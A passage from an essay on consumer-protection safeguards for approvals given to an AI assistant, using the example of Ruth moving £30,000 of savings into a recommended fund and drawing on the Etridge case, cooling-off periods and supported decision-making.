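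A week of delay might achieve little if she spends every evening talking to the assistant about the fund. She could confirm her decision after a week without the assistant, but then her bills might go unpaid, and she might agree to anything to get it back. For a similar reason, Krieger wanted clinics to avoid asking heroin users for consent during severe withdrawal. The assistant could instead keep paying her bills and chatting with her but not discuss the fund. This would cause her little hardship, though it would only partly remove the assistant's influence. Neither kind of break appears to have been tested for its effect on people's approvals.

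### Permissions that end and actions that can be undone

A standing permission raises the same problem of inertia, since Ruth may leave it in place for years without thinking about it. Zhang and Xu insist on a right to revoke, but it helps only people who use it. The UK government's *Implementation of the New Subscription Contracts Regime* addresses this inertia in subscriptions through the principle that consumers should have a chance to reflect on whether to continue, because they will keep paying unless they act.

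Permissions could also expire unless the user renews them. This works well for a permission to invest, because Ruth's money stays where it is if she forgets to renew, but if a permission to pay gas bills expired, the bills would go unpaid. Frequent renewals would also bring back the habit of clicking without reading. If Ruth had 12 permissions that each expired every three months, she would face 48 extra requests a year. She could instead review all the small permissions together once a year, with someone outside the provider if she wished.

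Making an action easier to undo doesn't improve her understanding or freedom, but it lowers the standard her approval has to meet. If she began by investing £3,000 and kept the old account open, a fall of a third would cost her £1,000 instead of £10,000. Holding back the other £27,000 for a month would cost about £70 in expected returns, on the same assumption as before. The provider should not treat her approval of the first £3,000 as approval for the rest.

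### Helping without overriding

All these safeguards could end up stopping Ruth from doing what she wants. Supported decision-making is meant to avoid that. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. A supporter might explain the options or help someone communicate a choice, whereas a guardian decides for them.

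The Lords had a similar disagreement in *Etridge* with the Court of Appeal, which wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that a wife was free from improper influence. A solicitor who was not satisfied would have to advise her against the transaction and refuse to act if she persisted. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. In his view, a solicitor can give independent advice without approving the transaction, and a wife may make a financially unwise decision for her own reasons. He thought a solicitor should refuse to act only in exceptional cases, where it is very obvious that someone is doing her a grievous wrong.

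Supported decision-making suits Ruth because she is competent, but the assistant is already her main supporter. It finds the options, explains them and carries out her choice. More help of that kind would increase her reliance on it. She needs a supporter who has no stake in the decision and whom she can replace.

Safeguards can also insult people. Lord Nicholls thought many wives would be outraged by the questions a solicitor would have to ask before certifying that their husbands had not pressured them. The British committee that proposed cooling-off periods in 1962 admitted, in a passage Sovern quotes, that preventing responsible adults from making a bargain on the spot was "not inherently attractive". Ruth might reasonably object if her bank questioned her because she was 68 or fond of her assistant.

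A simple trigger, like the one for guarantees, avoids singling people out. Rules for assistants could apply to any user who moves most of their savings on an assistant's recommendation. Some people who don't need protection would lose a little time, but nobody would have to prove they were independent.

### A procedure for Ruth's transfer

Ruth's gas bill doesn't need these safeguards, because the sum is small and she can query a mistake later. A standing permission with a spending limit and a yearly review is enough. The transfer involves all £30,000 of her savings and may be costly to undo, so it justifies more precautions.

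The assistant would propose the fund but could not ask Ruth to approve it. It would send the bank the fund's documents, the alternatives it had considered and a statement of what the provider earns. The bank would then ask Ruth for her decision, so that she would not approve the fund just to avoid disappointing the assistant. The bank would also tell her that she can leave her savings where they are and keep her bill payments, so she need not fear the consequences of refusing.

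Next, a second AI would read the documents and list reasons against the purchase. It might find an exit charge, but the bank should not treat a report that finds no problems as proof that the fund is suitable. Ruth would then explain the decision in her own words. If she thought her money was safe from losses, the bank would correct her and ask again. If she still couldn't say what she might lose, or the second AI found a serious problem, she would see a human adviser at the provider's expense. Most users would not need an adviser, which would keep the cost down.

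She would then have a week in which the assistant did not mention the fund. This guards against haste and reduces the assistant's influence. At the end of the week, someone from the bank would ring and ask whether she still wanted to go ahead. If she said yes, the first £3,000 would be moved, and she would decide about the rest a month later. Banks sell investments too, so a bank with a competing product should have someone else ask the questions.

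After all this, Ruth might still say she wants whatever the assistant thinks best. The bank should not treat that as a judgment about the fund. It could still be a valid decision to let the assistant choose, but if she doesn't know how the assistant compares funds or what the provider earns, and doesn't want to find out, her savings should stay where they are.

None of these steps would make her original click valid, but if she goes through them and says yes, her new approval authorizes the transfer. If the money has already moved, she can decide in the same way whether to keep the fund. If she decides not to, the provider should bear any loss, because it moved her savings before getting an approval it could rely on.
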